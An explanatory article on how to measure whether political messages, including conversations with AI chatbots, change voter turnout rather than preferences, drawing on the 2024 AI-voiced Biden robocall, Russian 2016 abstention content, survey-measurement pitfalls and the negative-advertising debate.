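# Measuring whether AI persuasion shifts participation rather than preference

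## What does it mean to shift participation rather than preference?

Political persuasion is the attempt to influence what people think or do about politics. Researchers usually measure it by asking people which candidate or policy they favour before and after they see a message. But people's opinions affect the result of an election or petition only if they vote or sign. A message can therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion, by making some people more or less likely to take part. This matters for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because they can discuss politics with very many people, and most studies of their persuasiveness have measured opinions.

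A person's preference is the candidate, party or policy they favour, whether or not they act on it. Participation means taking part in a political act such as voting, signing a petition or donating. In elections, researchers usually measure participation by turnout, the share of eligible or registered people who vote, which they get by asking people or from official records. Some people hold firm views for decades but never vote, while others vote from a sense of duty even though they dislike every candidate.

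Mobilization is a rise in participation that a message or conversation causes, and demobilization is a fall. According to *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), a typical campaign can try to win over people who do not yet support its candidate, mobilize those who do, or demobilize the opponent's supporters. If it succeeds at the last, the result is differential demobilization, meaning that participation falls more among one side's supporters than the other's. This always changes the margin and sometimes changes the winner.

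### The arithmetic of a vote margin

Suppose Side A has 5,000 supporters and 60% of them vote, so it gets 3,000 votes. Side B has 4,900 supporters and the same turnout, so it gets 2,940 votes and loses by 60. If a message then lowers turnout among A's supporters to 58%, A gets 2,900 votes and loses by 40.

To get the same swing by changing minds, B's campaign would have to convert 50 of A's voters. Each convert moves the margin by two votes, since A loses one and B gains one, while a supporter who stays home moves it by only one, since B gains nothing. Demobilization therefore has to work on twice as many people. It may still be easier, because getting a lukewarm supporter to stay home plausibly takes less persuasion than getting the same person to vote for the other side.

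| What happens | A's votes | B's votes | Result | People who favour A in a survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 3,000 | 2,940 | A by 60 | 5,000 |
| A's turnout falls to 58% | 2,900 | 2,940 | B by 40 | 5,000 |
| 50 of A's voters switch to B | 2,950 | 2,990 | B by 40 | 4,950 |
| Turnout falls to 58% on both sides | 2,900 | 2,842 | A by 58 | 5,000 |

An opinion survey can detect a message that converts 50 of a candidate's voters but not one that keeps 100 of them at home, although both have the same effect on the result. A survey can also show a change in opinion that has no effect on the vote count, if the people converted were never going to vote.

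When turnout falls equally on both sides, as in the table's bottom row, the winner usually still wins. But the winner can lose if it has more supporters and lower turnout than the other side. Suppose B has 6,000 supporters at 51% turnout, which gives it 3,060 votes to A's 3,000. For each percentage point that turnout falls on both sides, B loses 60 votes and A loses only 50, so B's lead is gone after six points.

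Equal demobilization has consequences even when the winner stays the same. In the table's bottom row, 198 people who would have voted did not. Some outcomes also depend on total turnout. An Italian referendum to repeal a law is void unless a majority of eligible voters turns out, so discouraging both sides equally can keep the law in place. Petitions that need a fixed number of signatures can fail in the same way. A consultation with fewer replies also gives officials a poorer idea of what the public wants, even if the balance of replies is unchanged.

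### Reading an effect on turnout

The example assumed that the message caused the fall from 60% to 58%. A's supporters might have stayed home anyway, because of the weather or a dull candidate. Comparing people who saw a message with people who did not can also mislead, because campaigns choose whom to contact, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the message, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They removed political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen part of each group for six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election.

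The difference in turnout between two such groups estimates the average effect. Researchers express it in percentage points. A fall in turnout from 60% to 58% is two percentage points, but 3.3% fewer votes. If a message raises turnout by two points among one half of its audience and lowers it by two among the other half, the average effect is zero. But if those halves support opposing sides, the message still changes the vote margin.

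Chance also leaves small differences between the groups, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data. The method for calculating a 95% interval would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. With 1,000 people in each group, and turnout of 60% in the control group and 58% in the treatment group, the interval runs from a fall of about 6.3 points to a rise of about 2.3, so the result is consistent with both demobilization and mobilization. With 5,000 people in each group, the same two-point gap gives an interval from a fall of 3.9 points to a fall of 0.1, which barely excludes zero.

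### Intended and unintended demobilization

A message that urges people not to vote is intended to demobilize them. An exchange meant to persuade or inform can also demobilize people unintentionally. A voter might ask a chatbot to compare two candidates, get an accurate list of both candidates' broken promises, and conclude that neither is worth a trip to the polls. A campaign might attack an opponent to win converts but only dishearten the opponent's supporters. Political scientists have disputed for decades whether negative advertising has this effect.

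Measuring whether a message reduced turnout does not require knowing the sender's motive. Legal tests, however, can require proof of intent but not of effect. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, penalised the man behind the New Hampshire calls described below, it had to show that he meant to defraud or cause harm. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the law on falsified caller ID does not require that the deception worked.

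Voter suppression is defined by intent. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, define it as a strategy that demobilizes particular groups, or discourages or prevents them from voting. They sort online suppression advertisements into four types: calls to boycott the election, deception, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on the candidate of the target's own side. Under the last type, the same advertisement attacking a Democrat counts as suppression if the sponsor aims it at Democrats and as ordinary campaigning if the sponsor aims it at Republicans.

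### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, likely primary voters got calls that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice. The FCC counted 9,581 calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and paid a street magician $150 to make the recording. He also had the caller ID show the number of a local Democrat who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot.

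The recording exploited listeners' loyalty. They heard that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans and that "it's important that you save your vote for the November election." Nothing in it was designed to lower anyone's opinion of Biden. Someone who believed every word would have stayed home on Tuesday but still favoured Biden, so a survey of preferences would not have detected the effect.

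Kramer admitted responsibility and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The FCC fined him $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He lost on all four claims in a separate civil case. The League of Women Voters reported that the judgment awarded damages to three voters and barred him from running such calls again.

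No estimate of the calls' effect on turnout appears to exist, and it would be hard to produce one now. Kramer drew his targets from a list of likely Democratic voters, not at random. News coverage began the next morning, and the Democrat whose phone number he had used spent that day correcting the message for as many people as possible. The calls were also few enough that, even if each had reached a different voter and cut that person's chance of voting by two percentage points, only about 190 votes would have been lost.

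### The 2016 abstention content

The second case was much larger. Staff at the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg with close ties to the Russian government, posed as Americans on social media. In a 2018 indictment, US Department of Justice prosecutors alleged that in the second half of 2016 these staff began to encourage minority groups not to vote, or to vote for a third-party candidate. One post, on an Instagram account named "Woke Blacks", concluded that Black Americans would be "better off without voting AT ALL." An advertisement for another account, "Blacktivist", promoted Jill Stein of the Green Party. In the arithmetic above, Hillary Clinton loses one vote against Donald Trump whether her supporter stays home or votes for Stein, but turnout records list the Stein supporter as a voter.

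The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* found that Russia's Internet Research Agency targeted African Americans more than any other group. Phil Howard, who advised the committee, testified that the agency encouraged right-wing voters to support Trump. Other voters saw content encouraging them to boycott the election, choose someone other than Clinton, or become cynical about politics, which amounts to a plan for differential demobilization.

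It is unclear whether the plan worked. The US Department of Justice did not allege that the operation altered the outcome. Turnout among Black Americans of voting age fell from 66.6% in 2012 to 59.6% in 2016, according to BuzzFeed News' *Did Russia's Social Media Campaign To Discourage Black Voters Cost Clinton*. But Barack Obama was standing for re-election in 2012, and the two contests were too different to attribute the seven-point drop to social media posts.

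Eady and colleagues linked the survey answers of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds, and found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. This is weaker evidence about abstention than it sounds, partly because strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and they were unlikely to be the audience for a boycott aimed at Clinton voters. The only outcome that covered abstention also scored Clinton supporters the same whether they stayed home, voted for a third party or switched to Trump, even though switching changes the margin by twice as much as either of the other choices.

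Kim and colleagues came closest to measuring turnout itself. About 13,500 people agreed to use a browser tool that logged the advertisements they saw on Facebook in the six weeks before the 2016 election, and the researchers later matched them to official voting records. The researchers weighted the people who had not seen suppression advertisements to resemble those who had on 35 characteristics, including past voting. Turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen the advertisements and 67.75% among those who had not, a gap of 1.86 percentage points. The estimated drops in turnout were much larger among the people the advertisements targeted most, non-white voters in battleground states and in counties where minorities form the majority, though some of those estimates are imprecise.

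The study is careful, but exposure was not randomized, and weighting can only balance measured differences. The sponsors were many kinds of undisclosed groups, including the Internet Research Agency, so the gap is not an estimate of the Russian effect. It also excludes unpaid posts, which made up most of the Russian material. The Senate Intelligence Committee counted nearly 3,400 paid advertisements, compared with more than 61,500 Facebook posts and 116,000 Instagram posts.

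The gap also depends on the comparison group. It was no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues compared the exposed group only with people who had seen other political advertisements, or only with people who had seen none. They also found that seeing other political advertisements was associated with higher turnout, so part of the 1.86-point gap may reflect mobilization in the comparison group. The article's estimate of 4.7 million lost votes nationwide needs the most caution, because it equals roughly 1.9 percent of all American adults and would hold only if nearly all of them had seen the advertisements.

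## How can abstention, apathy and cynicism be measured?

Voting records show who stayed home but not why. To learn how a message discouraged people, researchers have to ask them questions, and a common guide to which questions to ask is the calculus of voting, a formula that the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968:

R = pB − C + D

R is a person's reward from voting, and they vote if it is above zero. B is how much they would benefit if their side won, and p is the chance that their vote decides the result. C is the time and trouble voting takes. D stands for duty and the other satisfactions of voting, such as showing support for a party.

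Suppose a voter would gain $10,000 from her candidate's victory and has a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote. Then pB is one cent, which is less than the bus fare to the polling station. If the formula is right, most voters must vote because of D or because they greatly overestimate p. But a large enough D can explain any vote after the fact, so the formula is informative only if researchers measure D separately.

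A message can discourage voting by lowering p, B or D, or by raising C.

| Term | A discouraging message | A question that could show its effect |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of being decisive | The race is already over | How close do you expect the result to be? |
| B, benefit if one's side wins | Both candidates would govern in the same way | How much difference does it make to you who wins? |
| C, cost of voting | The queues will take three hours | How easy or difficult would it be for you to vote? |
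| D, duty and other satisfactions | Nobody owes the country a vote | Do you see voting as a duty or as a choice? |

A single survey question often measures several terms at once. Until the late 1970s the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, measured duty with four statements, which *Measuring the civic duty to vote* (Blais and Galais, 2016) reproduces. One is that it "isn't so important to vote when your party doesn't have a chance." Someone might agree because they feel no duty or because they think p is low. Another is about people who don't care how the election comes out, so it also involves B. If agreement rose after a conversation with a chatbot, it would be hard to tell which belief had changed.

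### Routes that the formula leaves out

Someone who expects officials to falsify the count may see no point in voting, even in a close race that matters a lot to them. Researchers could treat this distrust as a lower p, but asking how close the race is would not measure it. They need to ask separately how confident people are that officials will count their votes accurately.

B also doesn't measure dislike of both candidates. It depends on the difference between them, so it is zero for a voter who likes them equally and for one who despises them equally. The second voter seems more likely to stay home. Asking people to rate each candidate separately from 0 to 100 will distinguish a pair of 80s from a pair of 10s, but asking which candidate they prefer will not.

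The formula also makes a doubtful prediction about people who believe that others aren't voting. When turnout is low, each vote is more likely to be decisive, so p rises and people should be keener to vote. But *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) describes earlier research in which people were more motivated to vote when they expected turnout to be high. That research relied on people's predictions of whether they would vote, which are a poor guide to what they do.

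Finally, someone who is eager to vote may still fail to because they are wrong about the date or which documents to bring. Their interest, sense of duty and stated likelihood of voting would look normal, and only factual questions about when, where and how to vote would reveal the mistake. The New Hampshire robocall relied partly on this kind of mistake, the belief that a vote can be saved for later.

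### Efficacy, trust, interest and duty

Political efficacy has two parts. Internal efficacy is the belief that one can understand and influence politics, and external efficacy is the belief that the system responds. The Political Efficacy Short Scale, from the German research institute GESIS, measures each part by how far people agree with two statements. One statement for internal efficacy is "I am good at understanding and assessing important political issues," and one for external efficacy is "Politicians care about what ordinary people think."

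The two parts of efficacy can move in opposite directions. A chatbot that clearly explains how a government ignored a petition might leave someone feeling better informed but also more convinced that nobody listens. An average of all four answers could then show no change. In experiments from 1994, people who watched attack advertisements had a weaker sense of efficacy.

Survey questions about trust and cynicism overlap. The ANES asks how often people can trust the government in Washington "to do what is right," and whether a few big interests "looking out for themselves" run it. The first question doesn't show why a person lacks trust. They might think the government is incompetent. Cynicism is a belief about motives, so measuring it requires questions like the one about big interests.

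Apathy is a lack of interest in politics or in its outcome. The European Social Survey asks people, "How interested would you say you are in politics?" Asking how much they care who wins measures their interest in the outcome. Thompson (2014), in *Exploring Political Non-Participation*, argues that political scientists have too often confused apathy with disengagement in general.

The distinction from cynicism matters because cynical people can be very active. Someone who believes every politician is corrupt may follow the news closely, go on marches and vote for an outsider who promises to remove the rest. In *The Young and Cynical*, a study of Dutch youth, cynicism had only a small negative link to the intention to vote and none to political activity. Devine (2024), in *Does Political Trust Matter?*, combined 61 studies from around the world and found that trust has a weak to moderate relationship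 with turnout and none with informal participation such as protest.

These are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if a message made people more cynical. But they are a good reason not to treat a rise in cynicism as proof of demobilization, and not to combine apathy and cynicism in a single "disengagement" score. A conversation about a corruption scandal could make someone both more cynical and more interested, and the two changes would cancel out in the combined score.

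Duty is harder to ask about, because most people know that they are supposed to vote. Many surveys ask how important it is for a good citizen to vote, and the great majority of respondents say it is very important. Blais and Galais point out that this question is about the public norm, not whether the respondent accepts it. They favour a question devised by Blais and Christopher Achen that makes both duty and choice respectable answers. Respondents are first told that some people feel they should vote regardless of how they feel about the candidates, while others feel free to decide each time. They are then asked whether voting is "first and foremost a duty or a choice."

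Blais and Galais recommend combining this question with three others: whether the person would feel guilty about not voting, whether voting is a way to show love for one's country, and whether people with no opinion have any reason to vote. They tested the questions on 22,072 people in seven European countries just after the 2014 European Parliament election. Duty predicted voting in all seven. Its standardized weight, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, ranged from 0.36 in Greece to 0.64 in Germany.

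Those figures may be too high. The survey relied on self-reported voting, and people who wanted to make a good impression could have exaggerated both their sense of duty and their voting. Having just voted may also have made people feel more dutiful. Still, the sense of duty seems to form early, since people whose parents had told them that voting is a duty scored higher in every country. A single conversation may therefore change someone's sense of duty less than their interest in a particular election.

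### Predictions, reports and records

Researchers can measure voting by asking people beforehand how likely they are to vote, asking them afterwards whether they did, or checking official records of who voted.

Rogers and Aida checked people's predictions against the records, using 29,403 interviews from seven US surveys. The table compares people who gave the most confident "yes" with people who said they would not vote.

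| Election | Share who voted after predicting that they would | Share who voted after predicting that they would not |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential | 86.7% | 54.7% |
| 2009 New Jersey | 45.8% | 29.3% |
| 2011 Wisconsin recall | 82.7% | 39.5% |

More than half of the people who predicted in 2008 that they would not vote did vote, but that group had only 201 members. Rogers and Aida suggest that some may have said no to end the call or to express disapproval of politics. Others may have been sincere, but then a campaign or their friends got them to vote. Protest answers would complicate research on AI persuasion, because a conversation that leaves someone disgusted with politics could lower their stated likelihood of voting without affecting whether they vote.

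Voting history was a better guide to turnout than people's own predictions. In 2008, it accounted for 10.8% of the variation in turnout by one statistical measure, compared with 4.0% for their predictions. Among people who had voted in both of the previous two general elections but predicted that they would not vote this time, 75.7% voted, compared with 64.8% of those who had voted in neither but were "almost certain" that they would vote.

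Predictions can still be useful in an experiment when they are only weakly linked to behaviour, but a change in predictions may correspond to a much smaller change in turnout. In the 2008 surveys, turnout differed by 32 percentage points between people who gave the most and least confident answers. If a message lowered the average answer by five points on a scale from 0 to 100, turnout might fall by about 1.6 percentage points. This conversion is rough because it assumes that people whom a message moves down the scale behave like people who were already there.

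Asking people after the election has a different problem, which is that many nonvoters say they voted. For *Validation*, Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012) worked with Catalist, a company that maintains a national voter database, to match 26,181 participants in an online survey about the 2008 election to voting records. Of these participants, 84.3% said they had voted, but the records showed that 68.5% had. Almost all voters reported voting, but so did 52% of the people with no record of voting. In comparable checks of face-to-face ANES interviews in the 1980s, that figure was between 25% and 28%.

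Poor memory doesn't convincingly explain why some people wrongly claimed to have voted. Nearly all of the interviews took place within two weeks of the election, and forgetfulness should also lead some voters to say they hadn't voted. Those who wrongly claimed to have voted were typically educated, partisan and interested in politics. This suggests that the people who feel the most pressure to vote are also the most reluctant to admit that they didn't.

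In an experiment, over-reporting makes a real effect look smaller. If 52% of non-voters claim to have voted, a true two-point fall in turnout appears as a fall of only about 0.9 points in reported voting. When turnout is near 60%, detecting the fall would take roughly three times as many people as it would with perfect records.

Over-reporting can also create an effect that isn't there. Suppose turnout is 60% in both groups, but a chatbot has persuaded some people that abstaining is nothing to be ashamed of. If the share of non-voters who falsely claim to have voted drops from 52% to 47%, reported turnout falls by two points although nobody's voting behaviour has changed.

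Validated turnout comes from voting records rather than people's own reports, but it depends on matching each person to the right record. Some researchers have argued that matching errors and faulty records account for much of the apparent over-reporting of voting in surveys. Ansolabehere and Hersh reply that people's reports of their race, party registration and method of voting nearly always agreed with the records, which would be unlikely if many of the matches were wrong. In a separate test on Florida records, Catalist's data agreed with the state's for 94% of people listed as voting in 2006 and 96% of people listed as not voting.

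The quality of a match depends on what researchers know about the person. Rogers and Aida matched 93% of the people interviewers had called from a voter list, but only 54% of those reached by dialling random numbers. The Pew Research Center cites an estimate that at least 11% of US adults are missing from commercial voter files. Some states also restrict access to voting histories, and some counties take many months to update them. In a randomized experiment, these errors should affect both groups about equally, so they are more likely to hide an effect than to create one.

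### Whether surveys themselves raise turnout

A survey about an election may remind people to vote. In *Why Does the American National Election Study Overestimate Voter Turnout?*, Jackman and Spahn (2018) tried to explain why the face-to-face part of the 2012 ANES overestimated turnout by at least 13 points. They attributed six points to over-reporting, four to non-voters being less likely to take part in surveys, and three to the interview itself mobilizing people to vote.

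*Does Survey Participation Increase Voter Turnout?* (Persson, 2014) used 14 Swedish election studies from 1960 to 2010 in which chance determined whether people were interviewed before or after the election. Official records showed higher turnout among people interviewed before the election. The effect was larger among those who were otherwise unlikely to vote, and it could last for several years.

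However, *Unintentional voter mobilization* (Mann, 2005) found no significant effect in three large field experiments during the 2002 elections in Maryland, New York and Pennsylvania. The Pew Research Center (2021) found no sign that repeated interviews had biased its panel's estimates of voting, though joining the panel slightly increased voter registration. The results may differ because a long interview at home engages people more than a short survey does. The type of election may matter too. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomized trials, describes an experiment that told people a surveyor would ask them after the election whether they had voted. This raised turnout by 1.3 percentage points, from 60%, in the 2010 congressional election, but had no detectable effect in the 2012 presidential election.

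If everyone in an experiment answers the same questions, the survey can't by itself create a difference between the groups, but it could shrink one. People who seldom vote may be the easiest to discourage from voting, and in Sweden the interviews also mobilized them most. Asking them about voting before they talk to a chatbot may partly protect them from the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

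### Ceiling effects and regression toward the mean

A scale from 0 to 100 for stated voting likelihood is less precise than it looks, because many people choose the highest answer available. In the 2008 surveys that Rogers and Aida studied, which offered four answers instead of a numerical scale, 9,272 of 11,025 people said they were "almost certain" to vote. This creates a ceiling effect, since people who give the top answer can't go higher, and some can become much less motivated before their answer changes.

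To see how capping answers at 100 distorts results, suppose motivation has no upper limit, but four people answer 100 whenever theirs is 100 or more.

| Motivation before | Answer before | Answer if motivation falls by 15 | Answer if motivation rises by 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 110 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 90 | 90 | 75 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 45 | 75 |
| Average answer | 87.5 | 78.75 | 93.75 |

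A fall of 15 in motivation lowers the average answer by 8.75 points, but a rise of 15 raises it by only 6.25. If a message to a large audience with the same mix of people lowers motivation by 15 among half of each type and raises it by 15 among the rest, average motivation stays the same. But the average answer drops by 1.25 points, which looks like demobilization.

Regression toward the mean is a separate problem, which arises because people's answers vary a little each time. Suppose 100 people all have a true voting likelihood of 80, but each answers either 70 or 90 at random. About 50 will answer 90 the first time. When a researcher asks those 50 again, about half will answer 70, so their average will fall from 90 to about 80 even if they saw no message. The average for the people who first answered 70 will rise by about the same amount, so the overall average will barely change.

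A researcher who looked only at the "likely voters" in this group would see a ten-point fall and might blame whatever happened between the two questions. Experiments that ask about voting likelihood before and after a chatbot conversation are open to this mistake. Researchers can avoid it by comparing likely voters who had the political conversation with likely voters in a control group, who should show the same drift. A control group doesn't remove the ceiling, which compresses the answers of both groups.

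### Questions that leave no room for abstention

Many experiments make people choose between two candidates, with no option to abstain. This is common in conjoint experiments, in which people compare invented candidates whose traits vary at random. Miller and Ziegler (2024), in *Preferential abstention in conjoint experiments*, show in theory that an option to abstain can change the size of a trait's estimated effect and whether the trait appears to help or hurt a candidate. Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) warn that forced choices don't always match the decisions people face in real politics. They propose having people rank the options, but a ranking of candidates alone doesn't show whether people would turn out to vote for their favourite.

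Excluding people from the analysis because they would not vote causes a different error. In the table, 1,000 survey respondents are split evenly between two candidates. The last two columns show candidate A's support under each method.

| What happens | Would vote for A | Would vote for B | Would not vote | A's share, forced choice | A's share, non-voters dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 450 | 450 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
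| 50 of A's voters give up | 400 | 450 | 150 | 50% | 47.1% |
| 25 of A's voters switch to B | 425 | 475 | 100 | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| 50 voters on each side give up | 400 | 400 | 200 | 50% | 50% |

A forced-choice question misses the 50 people who gave up on voting, because they still prefer A. Dropping the non-voters shows a loss for A, but the loss is almost the same as when 25 people switch sides, so a reader would probably mistake it for a change of opinion. Neither method shows a change when both sides lose voters equally.

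Some surveys drop people who say they may not vote before the analysis starts. In the 2008 surveys, interviewers ended the call when someone put their chances of voting at 50-50, didn't expect to vote or didn't know whether they would. That removed 749 of the 11,025 people, and about 65% of those 749 went on to vote.

It is safer to ask everyone which candidate they favour and, separately, whether they expect to vote, and to report each answer as a share of everyone originally assigned to the group. Even then, "would not vote" covers different kinds of people. *Distinguishing Occasional Abstention From Routine Indifference in Models of Vote Choice* separates occasional voters, who might sit out one election because they dislike all the candidates, from people who are consistently disengaged. A message can't reduce the turnout of someone who was never going to vote, so the measured average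 effect will tend to be small in an experiment with many routine non-voters. Past voting records, or a question about past voting asked before the conversation, can help tell the two groups apart.

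## Do negative advertisements keep people from voting?

A negative political advertisement attacks a candidate's opponent instead of promoting the candidate. In 1994, four American political scientists reported that watching one made people less willing to vote. Other researchers then found that people who remembered negative advertisements were more likely to vote than people who didn't, and a review of 111 studies found an average effect on turnout close to zero. Much of this disagreement came from the methods. In the experiments, researchers controlled who saw an advertisement but only asked people whether they intended to vote. Surveys and election returns contained information about voting, but there was no reliable record of which advertisements people had seen.

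### Experiments with altered advertisements

Ansolabehere, Iyengar and colleagues (1994), in *Does Attack Advertising Demobilize the Electorate?*, found that negative advertisements reduced intentions to vote by 5%. Their experiments were part of a four-year project with more than 3,000 potential voters in Southern California (McElroy, 1996, *Negative ads turns voters away from polls, study says*). Participants watched a 15-minute recording of a local newscast with commercial breaks.

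The researchers kept participants from guessing the study's purpose by putting the political advertisement in a break during the first ten minutes, saying that the study was about "selective perception of television news," and asking their questions only after the viewing (Iyengar, 2009, *Laboratory Experiments in Political Science*).

The advertisements were about real candidates in current campaigns, and the positive and negative versions used the same pictures. *Experimental Designs for Political Communication Research* (Iyengar, 2008) gives an example from the 1990 race for governor of California. In the positive version, the narrator told viewers that Pete Wilson or Dianne Feinstein "said no" when federal officials asked to drill for oil off the coast. In the negative version, the candidate "said yes." The narrator ended by saying the candidate would work to "preserve" the state's natural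 beauty in the positive version, or to "destroy" it in the negative one.

Because everything else was identical, only the wording or chance could explain a difference in the answers. But the wording changed both the tone and what viewers learned about the candidate. A Feinstein supporter who heard that she had approved the drilling had a new reason not to vote for her, whether or not the negative tone discouraged them from voting.

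The study compared negative advertisements with positive ones, which the researchers believed encourage people to vote. Some of the gap may therefore come from the positive ones making people more likely to say they would vote. The study also measured only stated intention, so any effect on actual turnout may have been much smaller.

Participants who saw negative advertisements also had a weaker sense of political efficacy and became more cynical about public officials and elections. The drop in intentions to vote was largest among viewers who didn't identify with either party.

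### The 1992 Senate races

In *Going Negative*, Ansolabehere and Iyengar (1996) looked for the same effect in real elections by sorting the 34 US Senate races of 1992 by tone. They called a race negative if both candidates relied heavily on attacks, positive if both largely avoided them, and mixed otherwise. Turnout averaged 57% in states with positive races, 52.4% in those with mixed races and 49.7% in those with negative races. Adjusting for other factors narrowed the gap between positive and negative races to 4.5 percentage points, close to the effect in the experiments.

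They also looked at ballot roll-off, which occurs when people vote in the main contest but skip a lesser one on the same ballot. In the positive races, 3.3% of people who voted for president did not vote for a senator, compared with 6% in the negative races.

Measuring roll-off, the share of voters who skip a contest further down the ballot, avoids some of the problems of comparing turnout between states. Strict registration rules reduce votes for every office, but someone who has voted for president has already registered, travelled and queued. If that person skips the Senate race, the reason is more likely to be something about the race itself. Turnout records also miss this abstention, because they list the person as a voter. Still, people often skip a contest because they have never heard of the candidates, so roll-off may depend on the amount of advertising as well as its tone.

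### Which voters should drop out?

Ansolabehere and Iyengar suggested three ways attacks could reduce turnout. If Smith runs advertisements attacking Jones, for example, some of Jones's supporters may lose enthusiasm and stay home, since that is easier than switching to Smith. This would be differential demobilization, which would benefit Smith.

The attacks may instead disgust people with both candidates. In that case, turnout should fall about equally among Smith's supporters, Jones's supporters and nonpartisans, and Smith would gain little. Or the attacks may weaken people's sense of duty and their faith in elections. Turnout should then fall most among people with the weakest ties to politics, and people's sense of political efficacy should fall too.

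The last explanation fits the experiments best, because nonpartisan viewers reacted most and viewers' sense of political efficacy fell. This is hard to reconcile with the book's claim that strategists deliberately use attack advertisements to reduce turnout. A strategist would want to discourage the opponent's supporters, and discouraging nonpartisans helps only if they were leaning towards the opponent.

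Wattenberg and Brians (1996), in *Negative Campaign Advertising*, gave another reason to doubt that negative advertisements keep people from voting. They thought it would be easier to change people's minds about a candidate than to break their habit of voting. Winning over an opponent's supporter also shifts the margin by two votes, while keeping that supporter home shifts it by one.

### Objections from surveys and official returns

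Wattenberg and Brians tested the theory on the 1992 American National Election Studies survey, which asked people whether they remembered any presidential campaign advertisements on television and, if so, what they remembered. Among people who complained that there was too much negative advertising, 82% said they had voted, compared with 76% of those who made no such complaint. Among people who described a specific attack advertisement, 84% said they had voted.

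The gaps were larger in groups that vote less. Among people who had not finished high school, 61% of those who mentioned negative advertisements reported voting, compared with 45% of the rest. For independents who leaned towards a party, the figures were 86% and 68%. The experiments would predict the opposite, since in them negative advertisements seemed to discourage nonpartisans most.

After Wattenberg and Brians adjusted for education, age, interest in the campaign and other differences, the association between mentioning a negative advertisement and voting was barely statistically significant, and it depended heavily on the date of the interview. For someone with a 75% chance of voting, the estimates imply that mentioning a negative advertisement was associated with a chance of about 85% if the interview was in September, but only about 76% if it was later. The estimated difference between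 the two periods is imprecise, but the evidence of mobilization comes mostly from people interviewed before the last weeks of the campaign. In the published version of the article, Wattenberg and Brians (1999) made the weaker claim that the survey gave "no evidence of a turnout disadvantage."

They also checked the Senate figures against the official returns. In Ohio, where the race was negative, roll-off was 9.4% in the original data but 2.8% in the official returns, apparently because the original data omitted votes for minor Senate candidates. The same mistake seems to have inflated roll-off in Kansas, where the race was positive, so not every error supported the theory. Ansolabehere explained that the team had excluded absentee ballots because people cast them before the final burst of advertising. But absentee voters in the survey were about as likely as other voters to remember presidential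 advertisements, and excluding their ballots couldn't account for all the discrepancies.

| Tone of the race | Turnout, original data | Turnout, official returns | Roll-off, original data | Roll-off, official returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 57.0% | 58.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Mixed | 52.4% | 50.3% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Negative | 49.7% | 51.8% | 6.0% | 3.6% |

The corrections weakened the roll-off result most. The gap in roll-off between positive and negative races shrank from 2.7 points to 0.8, and roll-off was highest in the mixed races, which the theory doesn't predict. The turnout gap barely changed, falling from 7.3 points to 7.1.

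That gap may have little to do with advertising, though. Turnout was lowest in the former Confederate states, which made up four of the 15 states with negative races and none of the 12 with positive ones. The positive group also included North Dakota, which has no voter registration, and Wisconsin, where people could register on election day. When Wattenberg and Brians adjusted for region and registration rules, the relationship between tone and turnout was no longer statistically significant. But they had only 33 states to compare, so the test could easily have missed a real effect of a few points. The Senate data are better described as inconclusive than as evidence that tone doesn't matter.

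### Why remembering an advertisement differs from seeing it

Ansolabehere, Iyengar and Simon (1999), in *Replicating Experiments Using Aggregate and Survey Data*, replied that people's memories are a poor measure of what they have seen. In their own experiments, more than half of the participants who saw a political advertisement couldn't recall it about 30 minutes later. People make the opposite mistake too. Iyengar describes a study by Lynn Vavreck in which nearly half of a control group that had not been shown a public service message said they had seen it or couldn't remember.

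If these mistakes were random, they would mostly make a real effect look smaller. But people who follow politics are more likely both to remember an advertisement and to vote, so a demobilizing advertisement can look like a mobilizing one. Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement that lowers everyone's chance of voting by five points.

| Group | People | Remember the advertisement | Turnout if they had not seen it | Turnout after seeing it |
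|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in politics | 500 | 300 | 90% | 85% |
| Not interested | 500 | 100 | 50% | 45% |

Turnout is 75% among the 400 people who remember the advertisement (300 vote) and 58% among the 600 who don't (350 vote). A survey would find turnout 17 points higher among those who remember the advertisement, even though the advertisement reduced turnout in both groups.

Wattenberg and Brians did adjust for interest in the campaign, which would remove the false result in this example. But their survey sorted people into only three levels of interest, and people within each level still differ. They also adjusted for efficacy. If negative advertisements discourage people by making them feel powerless, comparing only people who feel equally powerless will hide part of the effect.

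The 1999 reply used instrumental variables to try to solve the problem. An instrument is a factor that affects whether people remember an advertisement but has no other connection to whether they vote. Researchers use the instrument to predict who will remember the advertisement, then compare turnout with those predictions instead of with people's actual answers, which removes the influence of political interest. In the reply's analysis, the result reversed, and negative advertising was associated with lower turnout.

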